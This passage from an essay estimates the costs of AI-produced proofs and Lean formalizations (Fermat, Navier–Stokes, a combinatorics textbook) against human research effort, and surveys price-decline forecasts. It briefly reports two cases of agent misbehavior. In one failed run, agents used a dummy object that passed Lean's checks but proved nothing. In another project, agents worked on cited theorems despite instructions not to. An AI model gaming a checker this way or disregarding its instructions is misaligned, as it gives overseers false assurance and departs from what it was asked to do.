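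Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis on November 20. Binder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) notes that he had worked with internal Claude models. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean. Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers. On the day of the announcement, Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) noted that Alpöge had not disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing he had used.

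The length of the proof gives a rough lower limit on the cost. If a model wrote every line, at 10 to 20 tokens each, the final text alone took 170 to 340 million output tokens. At the $50 per million that Anthropic charges for Claude Fable 5.1, writing it once would cost $8,500 to $17,000. The full cost must be higher, because the models also had to find the argument, read earlier parts of the proof and correct mistakes. Alpöge has released nothing that sets an upper limit, so the total could be $100,000 or many millions.

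*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge on the division of labor. He says he had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simplified setting and found the corresponding setting for the real problem. Claude then took the lead and, among much else, proposed a surprising length for a chain of transformations central to the proof. Alpöge's timeline runs from October 6, when OpenAI announced a result, to November 16, so the work took about six weeks and built on a discovery that OpenAI had paid for.

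An earlier attempt by Anthropic shows how hard it can be to assign a cost to one result. Someone had asked Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis. The attempt failed but produced a new theorem about the zeros of the zeta function, as Anthropic reported in August. The run could be counted as failed spending on the Riemann hypothesis or as the cost of the smaller theorem, which nobody had set out to prove. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians then examined the work, and a third employee helped Claude formalize it.

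### How the companies have answered their critics

Tao's complaint about unreported failures may have had some effect, since later announcements are better in this respect. OpenAI didn't say in its May and August announcements how many problems it had tried. In September it published the tokens used on all the problems it attempted, but not a full list of the problems. In October it gave the approximate number of problems, but not the tokens. Outsiders could calculate a cost per result if OpenAI published both figures for the same effort.

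The missing figures matter because failed attempts can be expensive. Scientific American describes a test in which the best system, which queried a "council" of other companies' models when it got stuck, answered six or seven out of ten problems correctly. But the mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid says that in some cases the models cost almost $1,000 to run and still got the answer wrong.

Critics also point out that AI systems draw on human guidance and earlier mathematics. When systems from OpenAI and Harmonic together solved an Erdős problem in January, some mathematicians said the solution differed little from earlier human work. Tao compared the technology to a clever student who has memorized everything for the test without deeply understanding it. The comparison no longer describes the models' abilities well, since the unit distance proof used methods from algebraic number theory that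 surprised specialists in both fields. It still applies to cost, because the published figures cover only the last step of a longer line of research.

OpenAI has disclosed more about human guidance than about the cost of failed attempts. Its Navier–Stokes announcement describes how researchers moved agents and ideas between groups, and the company offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all of its prompts. For the October release, it published the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the results. Leech and colleagues object to OpenAI calling these summaries "reasoning traces". The summaries can show which ideas the model tried, but outsiders need the token counts of the raw attempts to calculate their cost.

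## The cost of formalizing known proofs

A team that starts from a finished proof mainly has to write it in Lean rather than find the argument. That can still take a lot of work, because written proofs leave out so much. Hales's *Formal Proof* gives the example of a mathematician who shows that a network can lie flat without crossing edges by drawing it. The formal version needs a careful argument in place of the picture.

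Formalization also gives the clearest comparison between AI systems and people, because both start from the same text and a proof checker can verify whether they have finished. People had been formalizing proofs for decades before language models could, so there are records and estimates of how long it takes people.

### How long it takes people

The usual rule of thumb, 40 hours per page, comes from *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics* (Barendregt and Wiedijk, 2005), which estimates that one page of an undergraduate textbook takes a working week to formalize. Writing a good informal version of the page takes about half a day, a tenth as long.

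Wiedijk, in *Estimating the Cost of a Standard Library for a Mathematical Proof Checker*, had earlier reached a slightly higher figure from two projects, in which a megabyte of formal text took about two and three person-years. A textbook page holds about 3 kilobytes, and its formal version is about four times as long:

3 × 4 kilobytes × 2.5 person-years per megabyte ≈ 0.03 person-years.

That is 50 to 60 hours, depending on the length of the working year. Individual results vary widely around this average. A textbook may give only a few lines to the Jordan curve theorem (a closed loop divides the plane into an inside and an outside). One group had spent about four person-years formalizing it and still hadn't finished.

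The Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal spheres, shows how much work it can take to formalize a hard research proof. According to *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015), Ferguson and Hales proved the conjecture in 1998, Hales announced a project to formalize the proof in January 2003, and major work on the text began in 2008. The project grew into a large international collaboration. It ended on August 10, 2014, according to the paper's published version. An early forecast put the work at 20 person-years, or about 36,000 hours. The team used two older proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle. A computer can check the main statement in about five hours, not including three large calculations that are verified separately.

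There is no total for the human work of formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, started a community project to formalize it in 2024. He has a five-year grant for the work, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. The project was still under way when Anthropic's model finished a formal proof.

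### Papers and a textbook

*Beyond the Library* describes Theo, a harness that formalizes research papers with Claude models. Its developers ran it on seven papers, using tokens that would have cost $13,681 at API list prices. At those prices, individual papers ranged from $438 to $4,527. The team instead paid about $1,200 for six months of subscriptions.

These prices cover only each paper's main theorems. In five of the seven papers, Theo also accepted between one and three results as axioms, using them without proof. Most were theorems from earlier work that the paper cites. *Beyond the Library* defends this as the standard of peer review, since referees don't usually recheck cited theorems either.

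*LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) allowed no such axioms. Its harness used GPT-5.5 to formalize seven theorems from two papers on Erdős problems. The three runs cost $189, $257 and $624, an average of about $153 per theorem. These figures exclude an earlier version of the harness, which worked on one of the papers for about 12 days without completing any of its main theorems. Reported formalization costs can therefore omit failed attempts too, although a team that starts from a correct proof already knows that one exists.

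The largest project with detailed token counts formalized a graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics of more than 500 pages. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 30,000 Claude Opus 4.5 agents formalized the book's 340 main theorems and definitions in a week. The agents used 83 billion input tokens and 561 million output tokens, which would have cost $430,000 without caching. The logs didn't record how much input came from the cache. Assuming all conversations were of similar length, the team estimated the real cost at about $100,000, or $200 per page.

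### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Anthropic's run lasted from August 7 to August 17, 2026. Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents used about 6 billion output tokens and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many as Mathlib contains. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* says that people wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally commented on priorities, but wrote none of the mathematics.

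Anthropic did not publish a cost. It used an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, whose output costs $50 per million tokens, so the output would cost a customer

6,000 million tokens × $50 per million = $300,000.

The $300,000 leaves out input tokens, so the full API-equivalent cost would be higher. A commenter on Hacker News got the same figure and thought it must be too high because of caching, but caching lowers the price of input, not output. Output made up about 14% of the estimated bill for the textbook. With the same share here, the total would be about $2.1 million. In Theo's two latest runs, the share was only about 5%, which would imply a total of about $6 million. The range is wide because Anthropic didn't disclose the number of input tokens.

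The 6 billion token figure also seems to exclude several failed attempts, in which the agents lost track of the state of the project. About 7% of the final proof, not counting boilerplate, came from those attempts.

Claude's eleven days and Buzzard's five-year grant did not cover quite the same task. Buzzard's project is formalizing a modern proof, while Claude followed a 1995 account of Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor's original argument. Claude also had a head start, because it adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and a related one. The results also differ in quality, since Anthropic says most of Claude's code is not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept.

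Ordinary subscriptions may be enough to formalize smaller theorems. In another Anthropic experiment, agents on three personal Claude plans took three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes.

### Navier–Stokes in 17 hours

GPT-6 Astra spent 17 hours formalizing and checking the Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI has not disclosed how many agents ran, how many tokens they used or what the work cost, so the available figures for these are outsiders' estimates.

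Cook, in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimated how long people would have taken to formalize the 166-page paper:

166 pages × 40 hours × 20 = 132,800 hours.

The factor of 20 is Cook's assumption about how much harder a research paper is than a textbook. Without it, the total is 6,640 hours. Cook compares the 132,800 hours with OpenAI's 17 and concludes that the cost has fallen by four orders of magnitude. But the 17 hours are elapsed time, and many agents may have worked in parallel. A thousand agents running for all 17 hours would total 17,000 agent-hours.

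A commenter on Cook's post estimated the compute cost at $1 million to $2 million, without explaining why. At the 41 to 95 tokens per second estimated above for the discovery run, one agent would write 2.5 to 5.8 million tokens in 17 hours, which would cost about $125 to $290 at Astra's list price. Output costing $1 million to $2 million would require between 3,400 and 16,000 agents, while the output of 100 agents would cost only $12,500 to $29,000. OpenAI had about 10,000 agents working on the proof itself, so the commenter's estimate is possible, but the cost could also have been far lower.

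Formalization can also delay the release of a result. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), Tristan Buckmaster released three Lean-verified results on related equations but held back a fourth because its verification was not finished.

### People and tokens on the same textbook

The combinatorics textbook allows the most direct comparison, because the human estimates are for textbook pages and the token counts are public. At 40 hours per page and $50 an hour, people would cost

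500 pages × 40 hours × $50 = $1 million,

or ten times the estimated token bill of $100,000. The inputs are uncertain, so the table gives a range for each. The wages are assumptions, and so is the low figure of 10 hours, which allows for better tools since 2005.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per page | 10 | 40 | 60 |
| Cost of an hour's work | $25 | $50 | $100 |
| Human cost of 500 pages | $125,000 | $1 million | $3 million |
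| Token bill | $100,000 | $100,000 | $430,000 |

People cost 30 times as much as the model at the highest human cost and the lowest token cost, but less than a third as much at the lowest human cost and the highest token cost. If the model costs $200 per page and a person costs $50 an hour, the two cost the same when the person takes four hours to formalize a page. Gloeckle and colleagues claim only that their cost matches or undercuts the salaries of a team of experts, which is more cautious than the 40-hour rule would suggest.

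The token bill also doesn't include the researchers' time. They repaired the harness during the run and interrupted the agents a few times to redirect them. But much of the compute was wasted, and the team thinks the same model could do the work for a third to a tenth of the price.

### What makes a proof expensive to formalize

Page counts work poorly for research papers because a short paper can rest on a large body of theory that Mathlib lacks. For Wiles's 129-page paper, the 40-hour rule gives 5,160 hours, or less than three person-years, which is far too low for a proof that needed 13 million lines. The number of Lean lines per page shows how much the burden varies:

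| Source | Pages | Lean lines | Lines per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinatorics textbook | 500 | 130,000 | 260 |
| Sphere packing in 8 and 24 dimensions | 40 | 200,000 | 5,000 |
| Unit distance problem | 18 | 1.2 million | 67,000 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 129 | 13 million | 101,000 |

Gloeckle and colleagues chose a textbook that builds on material already in Mathlib. The unit distance proof needs number theory that Mathlib mostly lacks, but Theo formalized it in only 14,831 lines, for $2,481, by accepting two of the cited theorems as axioms. Zhang and colleagues tried to formalize the same proof without adding axioms, and their run failed. Its agents represented the missing number theory with a dummy object that passed Lean's checks but proved nothing real.

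Even where the library is adequate, a short phrase in a proof can take a lot of work to formalize. In one of the papers Zhang and colleagues formalized, a proof of about 62 lines became roughly 84 definitions and lemmas. A step the paper calls "a routine calculation" took about 14 lemmas, and the words "an induction gives" required a construction with 22 parts.

The source may also be wrong. Theo found a counterexample to a lemma in a published paper, so the paper's proof of a later bound did not work as written. Theo could not find another proof and accepted the bound as an axiom. LeanMarathon found and repaired a gap in a different paper. In such cases, formalization also requires some of the compute needed to find a proof.

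Long chains of dependent lemmas make it hard to divide the work. If agents start on a theorem before others have settled the definitions it uses, they get stuck or have to redo their proofs. In the textbook project, only about a fifth of the tokens went to agents whose work entered the final code. More than half went to agents that were lost when the system restarted, mostly because of early technical problems. Other agents reported that unfinished work elsewhere was blocking them, and the harness put them back in the queue.

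Parallel editing caused further waste. Three groups of agents separately defined the same kind of object, and a later attempt to merge the definitions briefly added a fourth. Finished work waited in a single queue, and other changes often made it incompatible before its turn came. Some agents also tried to prove theorems that the book only cites, despite instructions not to.

The Fermat run succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, a platform that maintains a graph of statements and the proofs linking them. The graph shows agents which statements they can work on next. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University lab whose researchers helped build Prove2Me, calls this shared graph the platform's key idea. Prove2Me also stores statements and proofs in separate files, which speeds up compilation. LeanMarathon has a similar graph and lets each agent edit only the area around its own lemma. Across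 its three runs, parallel agents added 135 contributions to the shared file without a conflict.

### What people still have to check

Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* that once Lean accepts a proof, people need to check only that the main statement and the definitions behind it match the source's meaning. This was easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, which involves only whole numbers and powers. A program confirmed that Claude's statement matched the one already in Mathlib. The Navier–Stokes problem needs formal definitions of smooth flows, forces and energy, so there is more to get wrong. One commenter on the blog Computational Complexity thinks a wrongly coded statement is more likely than a bug in Lean.

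Such errors can be subtle. One of LeanMarathon's target theorems states that a certain sum stays below a bound. Lean assigns the value 0 to any infinite sum of real numbers that doesn't converge, so the first formal version was true even of sums that grow without limit. The agents noticed this and required the sum to converge. In the textbook project, agents wrote two faulty definitions of a map that the book takes five pages to define. Other agents kept proving lemmas that happened to hold for the faulty versions, and got stuck on those that didn't.

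Developers use models to catch some of these mistakes. Theo removes the comments from the Lean code, has a model translate it back into ordinary language, and compares the result with the original statement. It also tries to prove well-known facts about each new definition, since a failure may mean the definition is wrong. Human experts then checked the statements from all seven papers, and the $13,681 doesn't include their time.

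The amount of checking depends on how many statements people want to rely on, not on the length of the proof. The Fermat proof contains 29,511 theorems, but a reader who cares only about the last one can ignore the rest. The textbook has 340 target theorems and definitions, and the team checked only some of the important ones by hand. If an expert needed half an hour for each, checking all 340 would take 170 hours and cost $8,500 at $50 an hour, less than a tenth of the estimated token bill.

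## Comparison with human research effort

None of the sweeps over open problems gave mathematicians the same list and budget as the models, so there is no direct measurement of what people would have charged for the same answers. Contests allow a closer comparison. In July 2025, the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted in Willison (2025), pointed out that contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad spend an average of 1.5 hours on each problem, while good research takes months or years. At $50 an hour, 1.5 hours would cost $75, while the h1 harness solved the 2026 problems for about $8 each.

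In March 2025, Daniel Litt bet that by 2030 AI would not autonomously write papers as good as the best few of 2025 "at comparable cost to human experts". He offered odds of 3 to 1, but by February 2026 he expected to lose, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). The bet specifies both the quality of the work and its cost, which the available figures rarely do. Those figures also depend on the unit used.

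### One paper in five units

In the December 2026 essay *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, Binder assumes that a person would need about one paper's worth of effort to solve a typical open problem. He estimates that effort at 0.37 years of full-time research, or 740 hours in a 2,000-hour working year. Binder calls this figure rough and probably optimistic, since some famous problems took one person seven years.

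Binder found usable data on AI compute for nine solved problems. On average, solving one took 2.7 × 10¹⁹ floating-point operations and cost $110. AI companies don't publish these counts, so Binder inferred them from indirect data and considers them highly uncertain. The dollar amounts all work out to about $4 per 10¹⁸ operations, so they are roughly proportional to the amount of computation, whereas the API-equivalent costs in earlier sections depend on list prices.

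| Unit | AI, one solved problem | Person, one paper |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars | $110 | $37,000 |
| Elapsed time | about 3 hours | about 4 months |
| Expert hours | close to 0, before checking | 740 |
| Energy | 37 kWh | 15 kWh (brain) or 74 kWh (whole body) |
| Computation | 2.7 × 10¹⁹ operations | 2.7 × 10¹⁹ to 2.7 × 10²³ operations |

The model is over 300 times cheaper in dollars but roughly level with a person in energy. Each row relies on different assumptions:

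- The dollar comparison depends on the wage, here $50 an hour, and on the price of computing. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the price of a given level of AI performance falls about 13-fold a year, so any such comparison dates quickly.
- Elapsed time matters to someone waiting for an answer, but it hides how many agents are working. The three hours are the average for OpenAI's October results. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, write that models can produce a decent result within an hour.
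- Expert hours treat computing as free. That suits a department with a flat-rate subscription, but not a company running 10,000 agents.
- The energy figure for AI assumes $3 per chip-hour and one kilowatt per chip, including cooling. The human figures assume 20 watts for a brain and 100 for a body, and leave out offices and travel.
- The last row requires a guess at how much computation a brain performs. The table uses a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, and some estimates fall outside it. At the low end, the model and the mathematician used the same amount. At the high end, the model used 10,000 times less.

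Binder puts the Navier–Stokes proof at 6.5 × 10²³ operations and $2.7 million, and treats it as an outlier. The earlier estimate of $6.5 million is based on list prices, so it reflects what a customer might pay for the output. Even the lower figure is well above the cost of employing one mathematician who succeeds. Andrew Wiles spent seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem, which comes to $700,000 at $100,000 a year.

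### The price of a paper and the price of an answer

At the hourly costs assumed for formalization, $25 to $100, the 740 hours of research per paper would cost $18,500 to $74,000. The hourly costs are not based on salary data, and the total covers only research time. A professor who spends 40% of the year on research would need about 11 months to put in 740 hours. Over those months, an employer paying $100,000 a year would spend $92,500, some of it for teaching.

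The comparison should count failures on both sides. A mathematician who spends 40% of each year on research and publishes one paper a year averages 0.4 years of research per paper, including time spent on failed projects. This is close to Binder's figure. Binder's $110, however, covers only successes. If the models succeeded at the same rate as in OpenAI's October release (372 of about 4,000 problems) and each failure also cost $110, each success would cost about $1,180, still about a thirtieth of $37,000.

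On Bloom's harder list of Erdős conjectures, each resolution cost about $10,000, but there were so few successes that the estimate ranges from $3,000 to $80,000. The estimated cost of a human paper falls entirely within that range, so the data don't establish that the model was cheaper.

The two prices also pay for different kinds of result. A mathematician writing the $37,000 paper may change the question along the way, settle for a special case or publish an interesting lemma, whereas the $10,000 pays for an answer to a question that someone else chose in advance. Bloom also picked conjectures whose solutions would merit a high-level journal, so settling one of the 68 on his list would probably take a person far more than the 740 hours assumed for an average paper.

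### What experts expect

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* reports mathematicians' estimates of the human effort needed for the first 14 entries on its list of open problems with checkable answers. The contributor of each problem guessed how long the mathematician most capable of solving it would need to work full-time to have a 50% chance of solving it. The estimates ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years.

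A time with a 50% chance of success can be converted into an expected cost. If the chance of success is the same in every hour of work, the average time to a solution is the 50% time divided by ln 2, or about 1.44 times as long. At $50 an hour:

| Time for a 50% chance | Working hours | Expected cost of a solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 40 | $2,900 |
| 4 weeks | 160 | $11,500 |
| 3 years | 6,000 | $433,000 |
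| 10 years | 20,000 | $1.4 million |

Four runs of GPT-6 Astra at Epoch AI's token limit cost up to $200 in output tokens, enough to pay a mathematician for four hours.

The human estimates are weak evidence. Contributors told Epoch AI that their guesses might be no better than noise. Assuming a constant chance of success per hour also favors people, because someone who has made no progress after a year is probably less likely to succeed in the next one. And the most capable person for a problem may be busy with something else.

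Contributors also estimated how many mathematicians had already made serious attempts at each problem, with answers ranging from 2–4 to 50–100. If each attempt took a month, the failed attempts at a problem would have cost $16,000 for two people and $800,000 for a hundred.

In program search, an expert might have matched any one of AlphaEvolve's results on 67 problems within a few months, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Three months of an expert's work would cost about $24,000. The cheapest way for AlphaEvolve to beat one published bound cost a few dollars, less than the cost of the expert time needed to set up a typical problem.

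### Failed attempts and neglected problems

The $700,000 figure for Wiles excludes the work of everyone who tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem before him. Nobody recorded those hours, but the rate at which famous problems get solved gives a rough idea of how much work goes into failed attempts.

Binder ranked open problems by how often they appear in the titles and abstracts listed in zbMATH Open, an index of the mathematical literature, and counted how many had been resolved:

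| Rank | Resolved per year, 1975–2025 | Resolved since May 2026 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1.0% | 5 | 96 times |
| 11–30 | 1.0% | 4 | 39 times |
| 31–100 | 1.1% | 23 | 57 times |
| 101–300 | 1.3% | 63 | 47 times |

Before 2026, mathematicians resolved about 1% of these problems a year. Suppose each problem occupied the equivalent of one full-time mathematician at $100,000 a year. Each resolution would then have taken 100 person-years and cost $10 million, more than the estimated output cost for Navier–Stokes. The figure of one mathematician per problem is invented, and the real number surely varies a lot. The $10 million also includes the full cost of failed attempts, although failed attempts at famous problems often produced other papers and methods that later work used.

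The ranking measures how much mathematicians write about a problem, not how hard or valuable it is. The speed-up does not measure cost. It includes results by people who relied heavily on AI, and nobody knows what all the teams involved spent.

Binder's ranking does help with another bias, that AI may look cheap because it solves problems nobody has tried. In the slides for *Integrating AI tools into day-to-day mathematical work*, Litt describes AI as a vast increase in "semi-expert attention" and gives the Erdős problems as an example. If a problem stayed open only because no specialist had spent a week on it, the comparable human cost is a week's pay, about $2,000. But the problems in the ranking are among those mathematicians write about most, and AI has resolved them at broadly similar rates across the ranking, so neglect can't explain those successes. It could still explain some of the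 low costs, because Binder has solving costs for only nine ordinary problems.

### Borrowed work

Models learned mathematics from papers that people wrote, and no price in this comparison includes the cost of writing them. This omission alone doesn't favor the models, since mathematicians also build on the literature without paying for it. Mathematicians spend years of graduate study learning that literature, and the $37,000 excludes the cost of those years, just as the $110 excludes the cost of training compute.

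The comparison is less fair when a model finishes something that people had nearly completed. Litt (2026), in *The End of Mathematics*, says that some autonomous AI results have this "last mile" character and follow deep recent work by others. Such a result should be compared with the human effort needed for the last step, not for the whole problem. Some of Litt's colleagues have become unwilling to discuss unfinished work because a model might complete it from a few key ideas. If that continues, both people and models will have less recent work to build on.

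Litt also describes different teams paying for the same result. Three groups produced very similar proofs of Feige's 1/e conjecture in probability almost simultaneously. After Alpöge posted Claude Fable's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an internal OpenAI model reproduced it. Litt thinks the added value of such repeats is little more than the cost of the tokens. People duplicate one another's work too, but a low price per attempt makes it easier for many teams to try the same famous problems.

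### Checking and understanding the output

Someone who spends 740 hours on a proof usually understands it by the end. When a model writes the proof, people still have to study it to understand it, which is an additional cost. If an expert spent 20 hours on each of the 722 manuscripts in OpenAI's October release, at $50 an hour, reading the whole release would cost $722,000. That is $1,000 per manuscript, about nine times Binder's average cost of solving a problem.

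DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, argue that the release will overwhelm human attention. They have held since 1979 that a theorem is accepted only after people have read, criticized and reused it. Human papers need readers too, so only the additional reading counts against AI. But a few hours of computing can now produce a paper that takes days to read.

Lean reduces the work of checking proofs, but Binder estimates that formalization cost an average of $940 on 49 problems, over eight times the average for finding a solution. Lean helps much less with understanding a proof. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes how Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a four-page note and published the formal proof as 17 million lines of Lean. At ten seconds a line, reading the code would take one person about 24 working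 years. Nobody needs to read it to trust the theorem, but someone who wants to know why the theorem is true needs a much better explanation than the code.

### Is proving theorems the main work?

A more basic objection is that these comparisons measure the cost of the wrong output. Litt (2026) writes in *A beginning for mathematics* that if the goal of mathematics were to prove theorems, a computer could do it by starting from the axioms and applying the rules forever. It could even resolve open problems by first conjecturing every possible statement in alphabetical order, but almost nobody would want the results. Litt says the goals are to produce and understand good mathematics and to train good mathematicians.

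In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, made a similar case in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. The proxy used to work because solving a famous problem was a sure sign of new insight. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the solution, ideally until a student could learn it from a textbook. The medalists fear that a rapid supply of true-or-false answers will leave no time for this process.

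In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis (2026) describes a theorem of his that was easy to state and prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that such a theorem should exist and finding the concepts to express it. One of those definitions later became the key to his proof of a well-known conjecture about reflection groups, and the conjecture brought him most of the recognition. A calculation of cost per theorem would likewise attribute the work on the definitions to the conjecture.

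If proving takes only 20% of the 740 hours, a mathematician's work on the proof costs $7,400, still 67 times Binder's $110 for the model. But a mathematician who bought the proof for $110 and did everything else by hand would still spend $29,600 on the rest, so the paper would cost only about 20% less than one done entirely by hand.

The main reply is that hard proofs need new ideas, so a system that finds such proofs does more than fill in steps. The number theory in the unit distance proof is an example, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that related techniques solved other important problems within days. The October release included a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had been stuck because they could not find a suitable way to define the whole numbers within the fractions. Leech and colleagues explain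 that the model's proof does not need such a definition.

The novelty of these ideas is harder to judge. In July, Epoch AI judged that even the most impressive AI results had only applied known techniques. The later paper on the zeta function introduces a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers such as primes, but presents its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Many good papers by humans also combine existing methods. Few mathematicians build a large theory from nothing, and none of these results shows a model doing so.

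Some mathematicians suspect that the profession is changing its standards to suit itself. In *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford notes that journals and prizes rewarded problem solving above theory building until AI became good at solving problems, and that AI may soon build theories too. Litt accepts that models are arguably weaker at building theories, asking questions and explaining, but advises against reorganizing the profession around those weaknesses, because models improve faster than universities adapt.

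People would still have choices to make even if a model did all of this. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, wants mathematicians to decide what they want to happen instead of asking what will happen to them. Understanding the results would also take work. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, has no doubt that mathematicians could do many new things with the ideas in OpenAI's 372 results once they understood them. He adds that people could hand that job to AI models if they were happy to.

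## What further scaling would buy

Most forecasts made before 2026 put AI research mathematics much too far in the future. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054. OpenAI's model solved one in September 2026. Todd (2026) reports the survey in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and admits to having given such a result only a 7% chance by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who expected it. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

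Forecasts of benchmark scores were more accurate over short periods. The original version of FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems with known answers. The median forecaster in a survey that Epoch AI reviewed expected a score of 40% by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7%. Todd's longer-range forecasts were 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but models reached 94% by September 2026.

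Todd partly blames a misreading of low scores. On the usual curve, a rise from 2% to 4% reflects as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a low-scoring model can be close to rapid gains. Todd had also expected a wider gap between problems with known answers and problems that need new ideas.

Some more recent forecasts have overestimated progress. In August 2026, the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki predicted that AI would solve about 99% of current mathematical questions by the end of the year, according to *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models. In late October, 51 of the 68 Erdős conjectures on Bloom's list were still open.

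All these forecasts are about dates and scores, not dollars. Future costs depend on how much a team spends per problem, how good its model is and what tokens cost.

### Spending more or using a better model

The h1 results allow a rough separation of the first two, because the harness stays the same. These figures are for the 100 research conjectures that mathematicians had already settled:

| Change | Before | After |
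|---|---|---|
| More spending, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66 solved at $25 per problem | 73 solved at $150 |
| More spending, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50 solved at $0.30 | 64 solved at $4.89 |
| Better model | 66 solved at $25 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 66 solved below $9 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

Raising the budget tenfold with the same model let Gemini solve about 9 more of the 100 problems and DeepSeek about 12 more. The sweep of integer sequences showed a similar gain of ten percentage points per tenfold increase. GPT-5.6 Sol eventually solved 78 of the 100 problems. If Gemini kept gaining 9 problems per tenfold increase, it would need a cap of about $540 to match that.

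The better model cut the cost of 66 solutions at least 2.8-fold, even though its tokens cost 2.5 times as much. At equal token prices, the cost would have fallen about sevenfold. Moalla and colleagues report a similar gain on the doctoral-level algebra problems of FATE-X, from 81 solutions at $113 per problem with Gemini 3.1 Pro to 90 at $38 with GPT-5.6 Sol. But a single pair of models from different companies can't establish an annual rate of improvement. Solutions to the 100 conjectures were also public, and the later model may have seen more of them in training.

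A better model can also solve problems that the older one would not solve at any budget. In a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord, Epoch AI points out that more reinforcement learning (training that rewards the model for succeeding at tasks) can have this effect. The Erdős list is consistent with this, since people and other AI systems soon solved at least 12 conjectures that GPT-6 Astra had failed to resolve.

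### Cheaper tokens

The strongest models have not become cheaper per token. GPT-6 Astra costs more than GPT-5.6 Sol did at launch. Prices for existing models fall slowly. OpenAI has cut Sol's input price by 20% and its output price by a third. The price of a fixed level of performance falls much more, because small, cheap models catch up with older, expensive ones.

The investment firm a16z gives the best-known example. In November 2021, only GPT-3 could score 42 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and it cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later, a small open model could do it for 6 cents, a thousandfold drop, or tenfold a year. Estimates for other tests vary widely:

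| Performance held fixed | Fall in price per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a high school competition | 3.2-fold | Erol and colleagues |
| GPT-3's score on MMLU | 10-fold | a16z |
| MATH 500, a set of competition problems | 24.5-fold | Erol and colleagues |
| GPT-4's score on doctoral-level science questions | 40-fold | Epoch AI |

Epoch AI found that inference costs fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year across six benchmarks. The fastest declines were also the most recent, so they might not last. Jean-Stanislas Denain, who wrote the reply to Ord, puts the usual decline at 5- to 10-fold a year, according to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026). Roodman estimates 13-fold.

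These rates already include the effects of both better models and cheaper tokens, so multiplying them by the gain from GPT-5.6 Sol would count the same progress twice.

The newest prices suggest that rapid declines continue. eChai Ventures' *AI agents* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, released in September, which the company says nearly matches GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price. Cached input costs $0.10 per million tokens, a tenth of Astra's rate, which matters a lot for provers. Take the hypothetical attempt that cost $40 with Astra, using 20 million cached tokens, 500,000 fresh tokens and 300,000 output tokens. If fresh input and output both cost a fifth as much, the new price is

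$2 + $1 + $3 = $6.

That is almost seven times cheaper, provided the cheaper model still finds the proof without using more tokens. On open problems, a weaker model may find nothing, as happened when AlphaProof Nexus ran with smaller Gemini models.

### From $6.5 million to $300

The output tokens for the Navier–Stokes proof would have cost about $6.5 million. Epoch AI allows $300 for one attempt at an Erdős conjecture, which is within reach of an ordinary mathematics department. Going from one to the other means a decline of

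$6,500,000 ÷ $300 ≈ 22,000-fold.

If the cost falls by a factor of *r* each year, this takes ln(22,000) ÷ ln(*r*) years. The table adds two less demanding targets from the comparison with human research, the price of an average paper and seven years of a mathematician's pay:

| Target cost | 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year | 40-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $700,000 (seven years' pay) | 2.0 years | 1.0 year | 0.6 years |
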